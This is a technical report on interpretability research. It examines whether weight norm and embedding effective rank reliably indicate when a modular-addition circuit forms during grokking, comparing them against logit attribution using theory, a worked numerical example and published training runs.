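# Weight norm and embedding rank as proxies for circuit formation during training

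## Circuits, weight norm, embedding rank and logit attribution

A neural network computes its answers by passing numbers through layers of weights, which training adjusts until the answers fit the data. In interpretability research, a circuit is a set of weights and activations (the intermediate values inside the network) that together carry out an identifiable computation. Accuracy curves are a poor guide to when a circuit forms, because a network can keep answering correctly on its training data while the mechanism behind those answers changes completely. Researchers can date the change directly with logit attribution, which splits the network's output scores, the logits, into the contributions of named mechanisms and tracks how one contribution grows. They often substitute two measures that are easier to compute, the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and the effective rank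 of the embedding matrix (roughly the number of directions that matrix uses). This report examines how well these two measures can replace logit attribution.

Most of the evidence comes from a single task, addition modulo a prime p. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to return the remainder of a + b after division by p. For example, if p = 113, the answer to 100 + 50 is 37. Researchers know in detail how trained networks solve this small task, which is true of very few tasks. The task may also be more representative than it seems, since *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) lists earlier reports of similar internal features in networks that learn other group operations and in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic.

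### The standard setting

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113. Its input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers, simply by looking up the token's own column. An attention layer with four heads then carries information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. There a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 hidden units processes it, each unit taking a weighted sum of its inputs and replacing negative results by zero, an operation called ReLU. Last, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the result into 113 logits, one for each possible answer c. If x stands for the vector at the equals sign after attention, the whole second half of the network is

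$$\text{Logits} = W_U\,\bigl(x + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}\,x)\bigr).$$

The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the logits assign to the correct answer. A network that assigns equal probability to each of 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, about 4.73.

Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. Their optimizer, AdamW, applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step, in addition to the gradient update. With their learning rate of 0.001 and decay parameter of 1, the decay multiplies each weight by 0.999, so a weight shrinks toward zero unless gradient updates counteract the decay.

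Under these conditions the network groks. It fits the training pairs almost at once, keeps failing on the test pairs for thousands of steps, and then rather suddenly gets them right. Nanda and colleagues divide the process into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, during which weight decay removes the memorizing components.

Later studies vary the setting. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, used p = 97 and trained both a transformer of almost the same design and a plain MLP that takes the two numbers directly. The MLP has no embedding matrix, so they tracked the rank of its first weight matrix instead. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, used p = 59 and, for most experiments, an MLP with learned embeddings. Much of the evidence for and against embedding rank comes from these two recent preprints, which have not been independently replicated.

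### The circuit for modular addition

The numbers 0 to p − 1 can be placed around a circle, like hours on a clock. Adding b to a then rotates a's position by b's angle, and the sum wraps around at p automatically. The network learns several such clocks at once. In clock k, the number x sits at the angle $w_k x$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, so consecutive numbers lie k steps apart on the circle. The embedding stores the coordinates of that position, $\cos(w_k x)$ and $\sin(w_k x)$, for a few values of k, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

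To get the position of a + b from the positions of a and b, the network has to multiply coordinates. Write $\alpha$ for a's angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for b's angle $w_k b$, so that a + b sits at the angle $\alpha+\beta$. Its coordinates are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta.$$

The attention and MLP layers do this part. What remains is a comparison with every candidate answer c:

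$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

Since $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed for each c, the output weights can store them, and the network doesn't need to multiply activations again. The expression reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer.

One clock would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With p = 113, the right answer scores 1 on a single clock and the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), about 0.998. Several clocks together separate the answers much better, because a wrong answer close to the right one on one clock is usually far from it on another. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On clock 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If all five clocks count equally, that answer totals about 1.4, while the right answer totals 5.

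Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights. The embedding matrix had appreciable size at only six frequencies, and the later layers used five of them. The combined matrix from hidden units to logits, $W_L = W_U W_{out}$, was close to rank 10, with one cosine and one sine direction per key frequency. A reconstruction from those ten directions differed from the real matrix by less than 0.55% of its norm. When they deleted all the other Fourier components from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions from the hidden activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than uniform guessing. I doubt many claims about the inside of a network have support this strong.

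A hidden unit only adds its inputs, so the multiplication has to come from the activation function applied to the sum. In the MLP of Mehendale and Chopra, that function is squaring. If a unit's input is $\cos(w a+\phi)+\cos(w b+\psi)$, with arbitrary phases φ and ψ, its square contains the product of the two cosines, which contains the term $\cos(w(a+b)+\phi+\psi)$. Weighting the unit's output by $\cos(w c+\phi+\psi)$ and averaging over many units with random phases cancels every other term and leaves a multiple of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a proof that weights of this form also work with ReLU units, in the sense that, for odd primes, the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the number of hidden units grows. The proof does not establish that training finds such weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses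 that question for two-layer networks, with the conclusion that each neuron settles on a single frequency, which the random starting weights determine.

The list of key frequencies can be long. In the MLPs that Mehendale and Chopra trained with squared error, 99% of the first layer's Fourier power was spread over about 45 of the 48 available frequencies, whereas about four frequencies held 90% of the power in their transformer's embedding. Periodic weights are also not enough to form a circuit. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) points out that an algorithmic solution needs the product terms, which combine a factor from a with a factor from b. An embedding could contain perfect cosines without anything downstream multiplying them.

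### Weight norm

For a network with weights $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ the weight norm is

$$\lVert\theta\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \theta_i^2}.$$

Nanda and colleagues plot the sum of squared weights without taking the square root. The norm and its square always rise and fall together, but halving the norm cuts its square to a quarter, so the steepness of published curves is not directly comparable when some show the norm and others show its square. Taking the square root of the sum of squared entries in a single matrix $W$ gives its Frobenius norm, $\lVert W\rVert_F$.

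The total weight norm combines the weights of all layers, so a change in it can come from any layer, and a change in one layer can be masked by an opposite change in another. In the transformer described above, the embedding accounts for about 6% of the roughly 227,000 weights.

### Exact, effective and stable rank

The singular values of a matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, are the amounts by which it stretches space along different perpendicular directions. Its exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values. This number is nearly useless for trained weights because random initialization and training noise leave almost every singular value at least slightly above zero.

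In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a version that varies continuously. They had signal processing in mind, where one often wants to adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank and cannot easily do so with a quantity that only takes whole values. Divide each singular value by their sum, treat the results as probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank}(W) = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

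If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. In general, it lies between 1 and the exact rank. Roy and Vetterli give the example of two strongly correlated random variables. The variables' covariance matrix has rank two, but its effective rank is only slightly above one because nearly all the variation is along one line.

Truong uses a second form, common in work on the complexity of grokking networks, which squares the singular values before normalizing:

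$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

Squaring gives the large singular values a bigger share of the total, so for the same matrix the squared form of effective rank is never higher than Roy and Vetterli's and is usually lower. Mehendale and Chopra use the original form, so an effective rank of 10 in their paper is not equivalent to an effective rank of 10 in the paper that squares the singular values. Both forms equal 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and both reach their maximum when all the singular values are equal.

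A third quantity, the stable rank, is

$$\mathrm{srank}(W) = \frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank takes less computation because it needs only the largest singular value and the sum of squared entries, but it is more sensitive to that singular value. It falls if the largest singular value grows while the others stay the same.

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so the norm measures their overall size. Effective rank depends only on their relative sizes, and Roy and Vetterli prove that multiplying a matrix by any nonzero constant leaves it unchanged. Shrinking the embedding uniformly would therefore lower its norm without changing its effective rank, so the two proxies can disagree even when both are measured correctly.

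Truong stresses that a matrix with a concentrated spectrum can still have full exact rank, and that its small singular directions can still matter for what the network computes, so a low effective rank doesn't justify discarding them.

### Logit attribution by frequency

For each candidate answer c, the logit is a function of a and b, so its values form a 113 by 113 table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of waves in a and b. If the circuit described above produced the logits, this sum should consist almost entirely of products of sines and cosines at the key frequencies, with four products for each frequency and twenty in all. Nanda and colleagues found this pattern in their trained network and used it to define two measures that they could compute throughout training.

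Write f for the full logits, $f_0$ for their constant term and $f_K$ for the part at the key frequencies. Then

$$L_{restricted} = L(f_0 + f_K), \qquad L_{excluded} = L_{train}(f - f_K).$$

Restricted loss is the loss when only the key-frequency part remains. It is high while the circuit is absent and falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the key-frequency part is removed. A memorized solution should be spread over the whole Fourier spectrum, so removing a few frequencies should hardly hurt it, but a network that relies on the circuit should do much worse without them. Excluded loss therefore rises during circuit formation, even though the ordinary training loss stays flat.

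Restricted and excluded loss are more informative together than either is alone. A falling restricted loss shows that the circuit is getting better at the task, and a rising excluded loss shows that the network depends on the circuit.

### Direct logit attribution

The other main form of logit attribution divides the logits by component. It rests on a feature of transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made central to the analysis of such networks: each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the unembedding acts on the final total. Because that last step is linear, the logit of an answer c splits into a sum,

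$$\text{logit}_c = u_c\cdot x_0 + \sum_j u_c\cdot h_j + u_c\cdot m,$$

where $u_c$ is the row of $W_U$ that belongs to c, $x_0$ the embedding at the final position, $h_j$ the output of attention head j and m the output of the MLP. Each term is the direct contribution of one component to that answer. Deeper networks simply have more terms. Most language models also rescale the residual stream by layer normalization before the unembedding, and statements of the method such as the one in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leave that rescaling out. The modular-addition transformer has no layer normalization, so there the sum is exact.

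Attribution by component is exact, but that does not make it better at distinguishing the circuit from memorization, because it would show a large MLP term in both cases. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the path around the MLP did not change accuracy, so the finished network's useful output comes almost entirely from the term $u_c\cdot m$. But a network that has only memorized its training pairs can also raise the correct logit through the MLP. Telling the two apart requires dividing the MLP's output further, and the natural way to divide it is by key frequency.

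Direct logit attribution, too, can fail in deeper networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns against using it for components that act mainly through later components, and *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes attention heads that score high without a real direct effect.

### What the measures cost

| Measure | Computed from | Prior knowledge needed |
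|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | All weights | None |
| Effective rank of the embedding | Singular values of one matrix | None |
| Stable rank of the embedding | Its entries and largest singular value | None |
| Restricted and excluded loss | Logits on the full table of inputs, plus the correct answers | The form of the circuit and its key frequencies |
| Direct logit attribution | Component outputs on chosen inputs | The correct answers and a sensible division into components |

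Restricted loss, as Nanda and colleagues computed it, cannot show whether the circuit is forming while a run is in progress, because it requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. These depend on the random starting weights, so nobody can look them up in advance. Nanda and colleagues took them from the finished network and applied them to the earlier checkpoints. Computing time is hardly an obstacle at this scale, since a one-layer network runs quickly on 12,769 inputs.

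Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply to small networks on one task, and they call for measures that do not depend on the task. Weight norm and embedding rank trivially meet this requirement, which is most of their appeal. They are suspect for the same reason, since a measure that requires no hypothesis about the circuit may respond to many things besides the circuit.

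### When a proxy counts as reliable

A reliable proxy should change when the circuit forms, so its timing should match the change in restricted and excluded loss rather than the jump in test accuracy. In the three-phase account, that jump comes during cleanup, after the network has learned the generalizing mechanism. A quantity that falls sharply at the jump may therefore mark cleanup well but change too late to show when the circuit formed.

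A proxy should also stay unchanged when no circuit forms. Checking this requires negative controls, such as runs that memorize their training data and never generalize, or networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, where there is no rule to find. Without these controls, almost any steady trend looks convincing, because a quantity that falls throughout training will be lower after circuit formation than before it, whatever the cause. For example, Mehendale and Chopra saw weight decay alone lower the effective rank of one of their transformer's MLP matrices, independently of grokking.

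The hardest requirement for a proxy is to order different runs correctly. For example, researchers compare networks trained with different amounts of weight decay and infer that the one with the lower norm or rank has the simpler or more complete circuit. A proxy can track circuit formation within each run and still order the runs incorrectly if its value depends on the training conditions or on when it is measured. Truong reports two training conditions whose embedding ranks were almost equal at the grokking onset (the first step at which test accuracy passed 90%) but differed more than threefold by the end of training.

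## Theory: why norm and rank should follow a circuit, and when they need not

Weight norm and effective rank are defined without reference to circuits, so any link between them and a circuit has to come from the way training works. Weight decay provides the link for the norm. If a circuit can produce the same logits as memorization with smaller weights, weight decay will gradually replace memorization with the circuit, and the norm will fall. The embedding rank is linked to the circuit's form, because the circuit needs only a few directions of the embedding.

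### The circuit-efficiency argument

In an appendix they label as speculation, Nanda and colleagues suggested that a generalizing solution has smaller weights than a memorizing one at the same training loss. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a theory with testable predictions. It treats the network as the sum of a generalizing circuit and a memorizing circuit, both of which fit the training data. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces from a given weight norm.

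The argument starts from a property of the cross-entropy loss. If $o_c$ is the logit of answer c and $c^*$ is the correct answer, the loss on one training example is

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{c\neq c^*}\exp(o_c-o_{c^*})\Bigr).$$

Once the network answers correctly, every difference in the exponents is negative, so multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 lowers the loss. The loss therefore always pushes the logits up, which in an ordinary network means larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. Training settles where the two balance. When two circuits supply the correct logits, the more efficient one needs less weight norm to produce the same increase in logits, so the total penalty falls if that circuit grows and the other shrinks.

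Varma and colleagues illustrated this by simulating two fixed lookup tables with trainable strengths. The simulation reproduced grokking only when the generalizing table was both more efficient and slower to learn than the other. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss, and when the generalizing table was less efficient, its strength never grew.

They also proved a theorem about where such a system ends up. Let $w_i$ be the strength of circuit $C_i$ and $P_i$ the weight norm that it needs at strength 1. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by the κ-th power of that constant, so a circuit of strength $w_i$ should need a norm of $w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i$. The quantity to minimize is then

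$$L_{train}\Bigl(\sum_i w_iC_i\Bigr)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i\bigl(w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i\bigr)^2,$$

where α sets the amount of weight decay. If all the circuits produce identical logits on the training data, the solution depends on κ. For κ of 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit survives. For κ below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to $P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$.

The simulation used κ = 1.2, a norm of 1 for the generalizing table and a norm of 2 for the memorizing one. The exponent is then −3, so at the optimum the generalizing table is eight times as strong as the memorizing one. If the two strengths add up to 1, the mixture has a norm of about 0.96, roughly half the norm of 2 that memorization alone would need to produce the same training logits. Researchers who read the norm as a sign of a circuit hope to see this kind of drop.

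The theorem describes something much simpler than a trained network. It assumes that both circuits produce identical training logits, which real circuits will not do exactly. It also adds the circuits' squared norms, which is correct only if they use separate weights, but in the modular-addition transformer they share an embedding. If κ were the number of layers, any network with two or more layers would end up with a single circuit, yet Varma and colleagues also trained networks in which memorization and generalization appeared to coexist at the end of training. They present the simulation as a check that their ingredients suffice for grokking, not as a quantitative model of it.

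A larger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the explanation depends on weight decay, while some networks grok without it. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar regularizing effect. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, trained with squared error, reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,700 steps without weight decay, slightly sooner than with a decay parameter of 0.1. In a case like that, the efficiency argument gives no reason to expect the norm to fall when the circuit forms.

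### The role of training-set size

When a new pair is added to the training set, a memorizing circuit needs additional weight to store it, while a generalizing circuit already gives the right answer and can stay as it is. The norm needed for a given logit size should therefore grow with the training set under memorization and stay constant under generalization. Memorization should need less norm on a very small training set, and the two should need the same norm at some critical size. The strength of weight decay should not affect this critical size, because it multiplies the norm penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

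Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers with p = 113. They trained memorizing networks on random labels and generalizing networks on large datasets. In the generalizing networks, they checked that more than 95% of the logits' norm came from waves of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. They summed over all 56 frequencies, so they did not need to know the key frequencies in advance. At a fixed logit size, weight norm rose with the amount of training data in the memorizing networks but not in the generalizing ones.

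The averages hide a lot of variation between random seeds. The norms of the memorizing networks covered a much wider range than those of the generalizing ones, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing networks. Among the generalizing networks, a larger norm seemed to go with larger logits only when comparing runs with the same seed and dataset size. Varma and colleagues suggest that some sets of key frequencies may be more efficient than others. So when two runs with different seeds have different norms, the seed may explain the difference better than the state of the circuit does.

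Training-set size also determines whether a falling norm should indicate that a circuit is forming. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the data until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy dropped to near zero, which they call ungrokking. As predicted, this threshold did not depend on weight decay. According to the theory, memorizing such a small training set takes less weight norm than the circuit does for the same logit size. Weight decay should therefore build the circuit on a large training set and dismantle it on a small one, and the norm needed for a given logit size should fall in both cases.

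The critical size isn't a fixed property of the task. One network trained from random weights on roughly 2,000 pairs reached about 70% test accuracy. Networks that had already generalized were at about that accuracy after further training on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because initialization and training history affect which circuits a network finds.

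### Norm minimization on the zero-loss set

The efficiency argument compares possible endpoints of training, while another line of theory describes the path the weights take after memorization. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) study gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a general loss with weight decay of strength λ. They prove that training splits into two phases as λ approaches zero. The weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay, until they reach a set of points where the gradient of the loss is zero. Much later, at times of order 1/λ, they drift along this set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

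In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Muşat (2025) proves a related result for squared error and illustrates it with a model that has two weights. The model computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. From a starting point of (−1, 1), gradient descent raises both weights equally until it reaches about (0, 2). The model then fits its training example, but it ignores the first number and doubles the second. Every point with $w_1+w_2=2$ also fits the example, and weight decay slowly moves the weights along that line to its point of lowest norm, (1, 1), where the model adds the two numbers. The norm falls from 2 to about 1.41 while the training loss stays close to zero.

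The starting point (−1, 1) also has a norm of 1.41, but the model outputs 0 for 1 + 1 there. The norm identifies the generalizing solution only among solutions that already fit the training data.

Muşat's general proof has two steps. First, gradient flow never increases the sum of the training loss and the weight-decay penalty, so if training starts from zero-loss weights θ(0), the loss can never exceed $\lambda\lVert\theta(0)\rVert^2$. A small enough λ therefore keeps the weights as close as desired to the set of zero-loss solutions. Second, the loss gradient near this set is almost perpendicular to it. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance from the set. The loss gradient therefore only holds the weights near the set, and weight decay alone moves them along it.

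The result requires a network that has at least as many weights as output values to fit and has already fitted them perfectly. It also assumes a smooth network, gradient flow, vanishing weight decay and a path that avoids singular points, where the zero-loss set may not have the regular local shape that the proof relies on. Muşat notes that the theory does not cover cross-entropy. Cross-entropy has no zero-loss set because a network with perfect accuracy can always lower its loss by scaling up its logits, as Nanda and colleagues point out. Boursier and colleagues allow more general losses, but they assume that training without weight decay converges to some point. This assumption can fail with cross-entropy, because the weights of a network that fits its data can keep growing forever.

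So neither theorem, as proved, applies to Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Training with squared error does not guarantee that the theory applies, either. Mehendale and Chopra place their MLP outside Muşat's regime because, late in training, its optimizer behaves like gradient descent with a very large learning rate, and the MLP's norm grows.

These theorems also don't show that a circuit will form, because norm minimization produces one only if the low-norm solution that training can reach is a circuit. Muşat tested this for addition modulo 37 by simulating a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units and 70% of the pairs as training data. At every step, the simulation replaced the second layer with the best possible one for the current embedding, which kept the training loss at exactly zero. The embedding followed an approximate formula for the direction that most reduces the two layers'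 combined squared norm. In five runs, test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000, and the embedding arranged the numbers in circles. This is good evidence that minimizing the norm can be enough to build the circuit's embedding, though the simulation used the predicted gradients instead of those of ordinary training.

Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, try to connect a low norm with generalization without mentioning a circuit. For a network that fits its training data under squared error, they derive a distance ε such that test accuracy is at least the fraction of test inputs within ε of a training input. This distance increases as the product of the squared norm and the sharpness of the loss (the sum of its curvatures in all weight directions) decreases. They conclude that a falling norm is sufficient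 for generalization but not necessary.

Even the sufficiency is conditional, because the bound also depends on sharpness and a smoothness constant, either of which could rise while the norm falls. For modular addition, the bound may guarantee nothing. If the input represents each number by a vector with a single 1, two different pairs are at least √2 apart, but ε cannot exceed 1, so the guaranteed accuracy is zero whatever the norm. The idea suits images better, because a test image can closely resemble a training image, and Tan and Huang also applied it to handwritten digits.

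### The rank that the circuit needs

The case for embedding rank depends less on how training works. Each clock uses two patterns in the embedding, a cosine and a sine, and all of these patterns are perpendicular to one another. An embedding that stores K clocks in a form that later layers can read linearly therefore needs exactly 2K directions.

A clock that is a circle of radius r in its own plane contributes two equal singular values of $r\sqrt{p/2}$. The effective rank, in both its original and squared forms, is exactly 2K for K clocks of equal size and somewhat lower when their sizes differ. Muşat's simulation came close to this ideal because the cosine and sine parts of each frequency became equal in length and perpendicular.

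For the five key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, the predicted rank is 10, which is approximately the rank of their matrix from hidden units to logits. Counting the directions in their embedding would give about 12, though, because the embedding also contains a sixth frequency that contributes almost nothing to the answer.

Mehendale and Chopra's transformer provides a further check. It has about four main frequencies, so its embedding should need eight directions. For each weight matrix, they counted the fewest top singular directions that keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. This number, which I will call the output direction count, was between 8 and 13 after generalization in every matrix they examined.

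It is much less clear whether memorization needs many directions. Excluded loss relies on the assumption that memorization spreads over the Fourier spectrum, which has not been proved. In principle, a network with enough hidden units to attach an arbitrary label to each pair could memorize with a rank-one embedding, which puts the 113 numbers at different points on a line. A low embedding rank is therefore compatible with pure memorization.

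A simpler explanation for the high rank early in training is that random matrices have high rank. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, the effective rank of the first weight matrix was 114.6 out of a possible 128 before training, and still about 116 after the network had memorized most of its training data. The rank can fall from there only if the circuit's directions outgrow the rest or something removes what is left of the random initialization.

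A circuit doesn't need a low rank either, because 2K is small only when K is small. The MLP's circuit uses about 45 frequencies, and its first matrix stores separate patterns for a and b. The limit is therefore 4K, or about 180 directions, which is more than the 128 the matrix has. As expected, its output direction count was between 122 and 127 after the network had generalized. A low-rank embedding also doesn't make the circuit easier to find, since limiting the embedding's rank from the start prevented grokking in 15 of 20 transformer runs by Mehendale and Chopra.

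### Changing the norm or the rank without changing the function

Both proxies describe the weights, and many different sets of weights compute the same function. The simplest case is two consecutive layers with a ReLU between them. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, so doubling the first layer's weights and biases and halving the second layer's weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If each layer's weights start with a norm of 10, this raises their combined norm from 14.1 to 20.6.

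The same exchange works for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. With the squaring activation in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, doubling the first layer requires dividing the second by four. Activations such as the sigmoid do not allow an exact exchange, because scaling their input by a factor does not scale their output by a fixed power of that factor.

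Training can rebalance the layers in this way. Since the exchange leaves the loss unchanged, the loss gradient changes the squared norms of both layers at the same rate, at least under gradient flow. The difference between the two squared norms therefore stays constant without weight decay and shrinks exponentially with it. A network could start with layer norms of 20 and 5 and end with 10 and 10, which would reduce its total norm by 31% without changing its function. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW do not follow this rule exactly, but such rebalancing may still occur with them.

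The effective rank of an embedding has a similar weakness, because it can change while the model's outputs stay the same. In a transformer without layer normalization, one can stretch certain directions of the residual stream in every matrix that writes to it and shrink them by the same factors in every matrix that reads from it. This changes the embedding's singular values, and therefore its effective rank, but not its exact rank or the model's outputs. Weight decay limits the stretching, since extreme stretching raises the total norm, but the function still does not determine the effective rank.

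Layer normalization further weakens the link between norm and output. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling the vector doesn't change the result, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added for numerical stability. In a language model that normalizes the residual stream before each layer reads it, doubling all the weights and biases that write to the stream leaves the logits unchanged. Weight decay can shrink those weights without shrinking the logits, so the trade-off behind the efficiency argument disappears for those weights. The scale of the logits then depends on other weights, such as the unembedding, which is one reason to vary logit scale separately from weight norm in experiments.

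### A numerical example

For p = 113, a 128-dimensional embedding is a 113 by 128 matrix with one row per number, so it has at most 113 nonzero singular values. Suppose ten belong to the circuit, two for each of five key frequencies, and the other 103 are noise left over from initialization or memorization. The table shows this embedding as the circuit first doubles in size and the noise then disappears.

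| Ten circuit values | Other 103 values | Effective rank (original form) | Effective rank (squared form) | Stable rank | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 113 | 113 | 113 | 53.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 110 | 97 | 36 | 59.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 65 | 17 | 11 | 33.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 31.6 |

Assume that later layers stay fixed and read only the ten circuit directions. Between the first two rows, the circuit's signal doubles and the logits change, which logit attribution would show as circuit growth. But the original form of effective rank falls by less than 3%, and the norm rises by 12%, when as a proxy it is supposed to fall as the circuit forms.

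Neither the circuit part of the embedding nor the logits change across the last three rows, so attribution would show no change. Over the same rows, effective rank drops from 110 to 10 and the norm from 59.8 to 31.6. In this example, both proxies mainly reflect the removal of noise, which belongs to cleanup in the three-phase account. They would still be useful for dating circuit formation if the noise disappeared while the circuit was growing, but that depends on the run and does not follow from the definitions.

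The measures also fall at different times as the noise disappears. Reducing the other singular values from 5 to 1 accounts for nearly all of the fall in the norm and most of the fall in the squared form of effective rank. More than half of the fall in the original form comes later, because 103 small singular values still contribute considerably to it without squaring. On the same run, Mehendale and Chopra could therefore date compression later than Truong would.

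Stable rank is the only measure in the table that responds strongly to the growth of the circuit, falling from 113 to 36. But it would have fallen further, to 29, if just one of the 113 singular values had doubled for any reason. None of the measures depends on which patterns the large singular values belong to, so replacing the ten sine and cosine patterns with ten random perpendicular patterns would destroy the circuit and leave every number in the table unchanged.

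## Norm and rank recorded beside logit attribution in the same runs

In the numerical example, both proxies fell mainly after the circuit had grown, as the noise disappeared. To check whether real training follows the same order, researchers have to record a proxy and a logit attribution in the same run. Nanda and colleagues did this for the weight norm, and Mehendale and Chopra later did it for effective rank.

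### Weight norm through the three phases

Nanda and colleagues trained their main transformer for 40,000 steps, using all the training pairs at every step. During the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized the training data. Excluded loss fell with the training loss while restricted loss stayed high, so the network was fitting the data without the frequencies it would later rely on.

Circuit formation lasted the next 8,000 steps. Excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of squared weights declined smoothly, while training and test loss stayed flat. Cleanup ran from step 9,400 to step 14,000. Test loss dropped suddenly and the sum of squared weights dropped sharply, while restricted loss continued to fall and excluded loss leveled off. Nanda and colleagues conclude that each phase corresponds to an inflection point in the norm, and they report similar results for their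 other models.

The norm fell while the circuit formed, but too smoothly to date the circuit by. The sharp drop that stands out in the curve comes from cleanup. A researcher who dated the circuit by that drop would place it after step 9,400, when it had already been forming for 8,000 steps. Plotting the norm instead of its square would make the drop stand out even more, because the same fall in the square corresponds to a larger fall in the norm when the norm is small.

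Some of the early decline in weight norm in any such run comes from weight decay and is unrelated to circuits. At this learning rate and weight decay, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to a quarter of its initial size by step 1,400, so its square falls to about 6% of its initial value. Most of this decay happens before circuit formation begins, so it probably explains little of the smooth decline afterwards.

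Nanda and colleagues infer from the falling norm that weight decay drives circuit formation. They also found that networks with less weight decay took much longer to grok, and that their networks did not grok at all without some form of regularization. These findings support the inference better than two curves moving together in one run, which would be weak evidence on their own.

The same run gives indirect evidence about the embedding's rank. Nanda and colleagues tracked the Gini coefficient of the embedding's Fourier components, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all frequencies have the same size and close to 1 if very few dominate. The coefficient stayed fairly flat during memorization and rose sharply during cleanup. Since each frequency needs at most two directions, the embedding's effective rank, at least in the squared form, probably also dropped mostly during cleanup.

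### A circuit that forms in stages

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends this kind of analysis from modular addition to group composition, the larger family of tasks that includes it. In the paper's main example, the network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to name the single rearrangement equivalent to performing both. There are 120 rearrangements and therefore 14,400 pairs, and the network trained on 40% of the pairs.

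Representations play the role here that clocks play in modular addition. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. A clock is a representation whose matrices are rotations of a plane. The network looks up the matrices of its two inputs, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. The main network used two representations. The sign representation assigns each rearrangement +1 or −1, and the standard representation assigns it a 4 by 4 matrix.

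To attribute the logits, Chughtai and colleagues computed the correlation between the network's logits and the logits that each representation would produce on its own. At the end of training this correlation was 0.51 for the sign representation and 0.77 for the standard one, and together they explained about 85% of the variance. The network learned the sign representation around step 250 and the standard one around step 50,000. The sign representation is of limited use because it only sorts the 120 candidates into two halves. Removing it from the finished network's logits raised the loss to only 0.0006, while removing the standard representation raised it to 7.23, much worse than guessing.

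Restricted and excluded loss, computed with these two representations instead of key frequencies, again divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, which Chughtai and colleagues describe as partially overlapping. Restricted loss had started to fall by the end of circuit formation, and the network generalized only during cleanup. Unlike in modular addition, excluded loss kept rising during cleanup.

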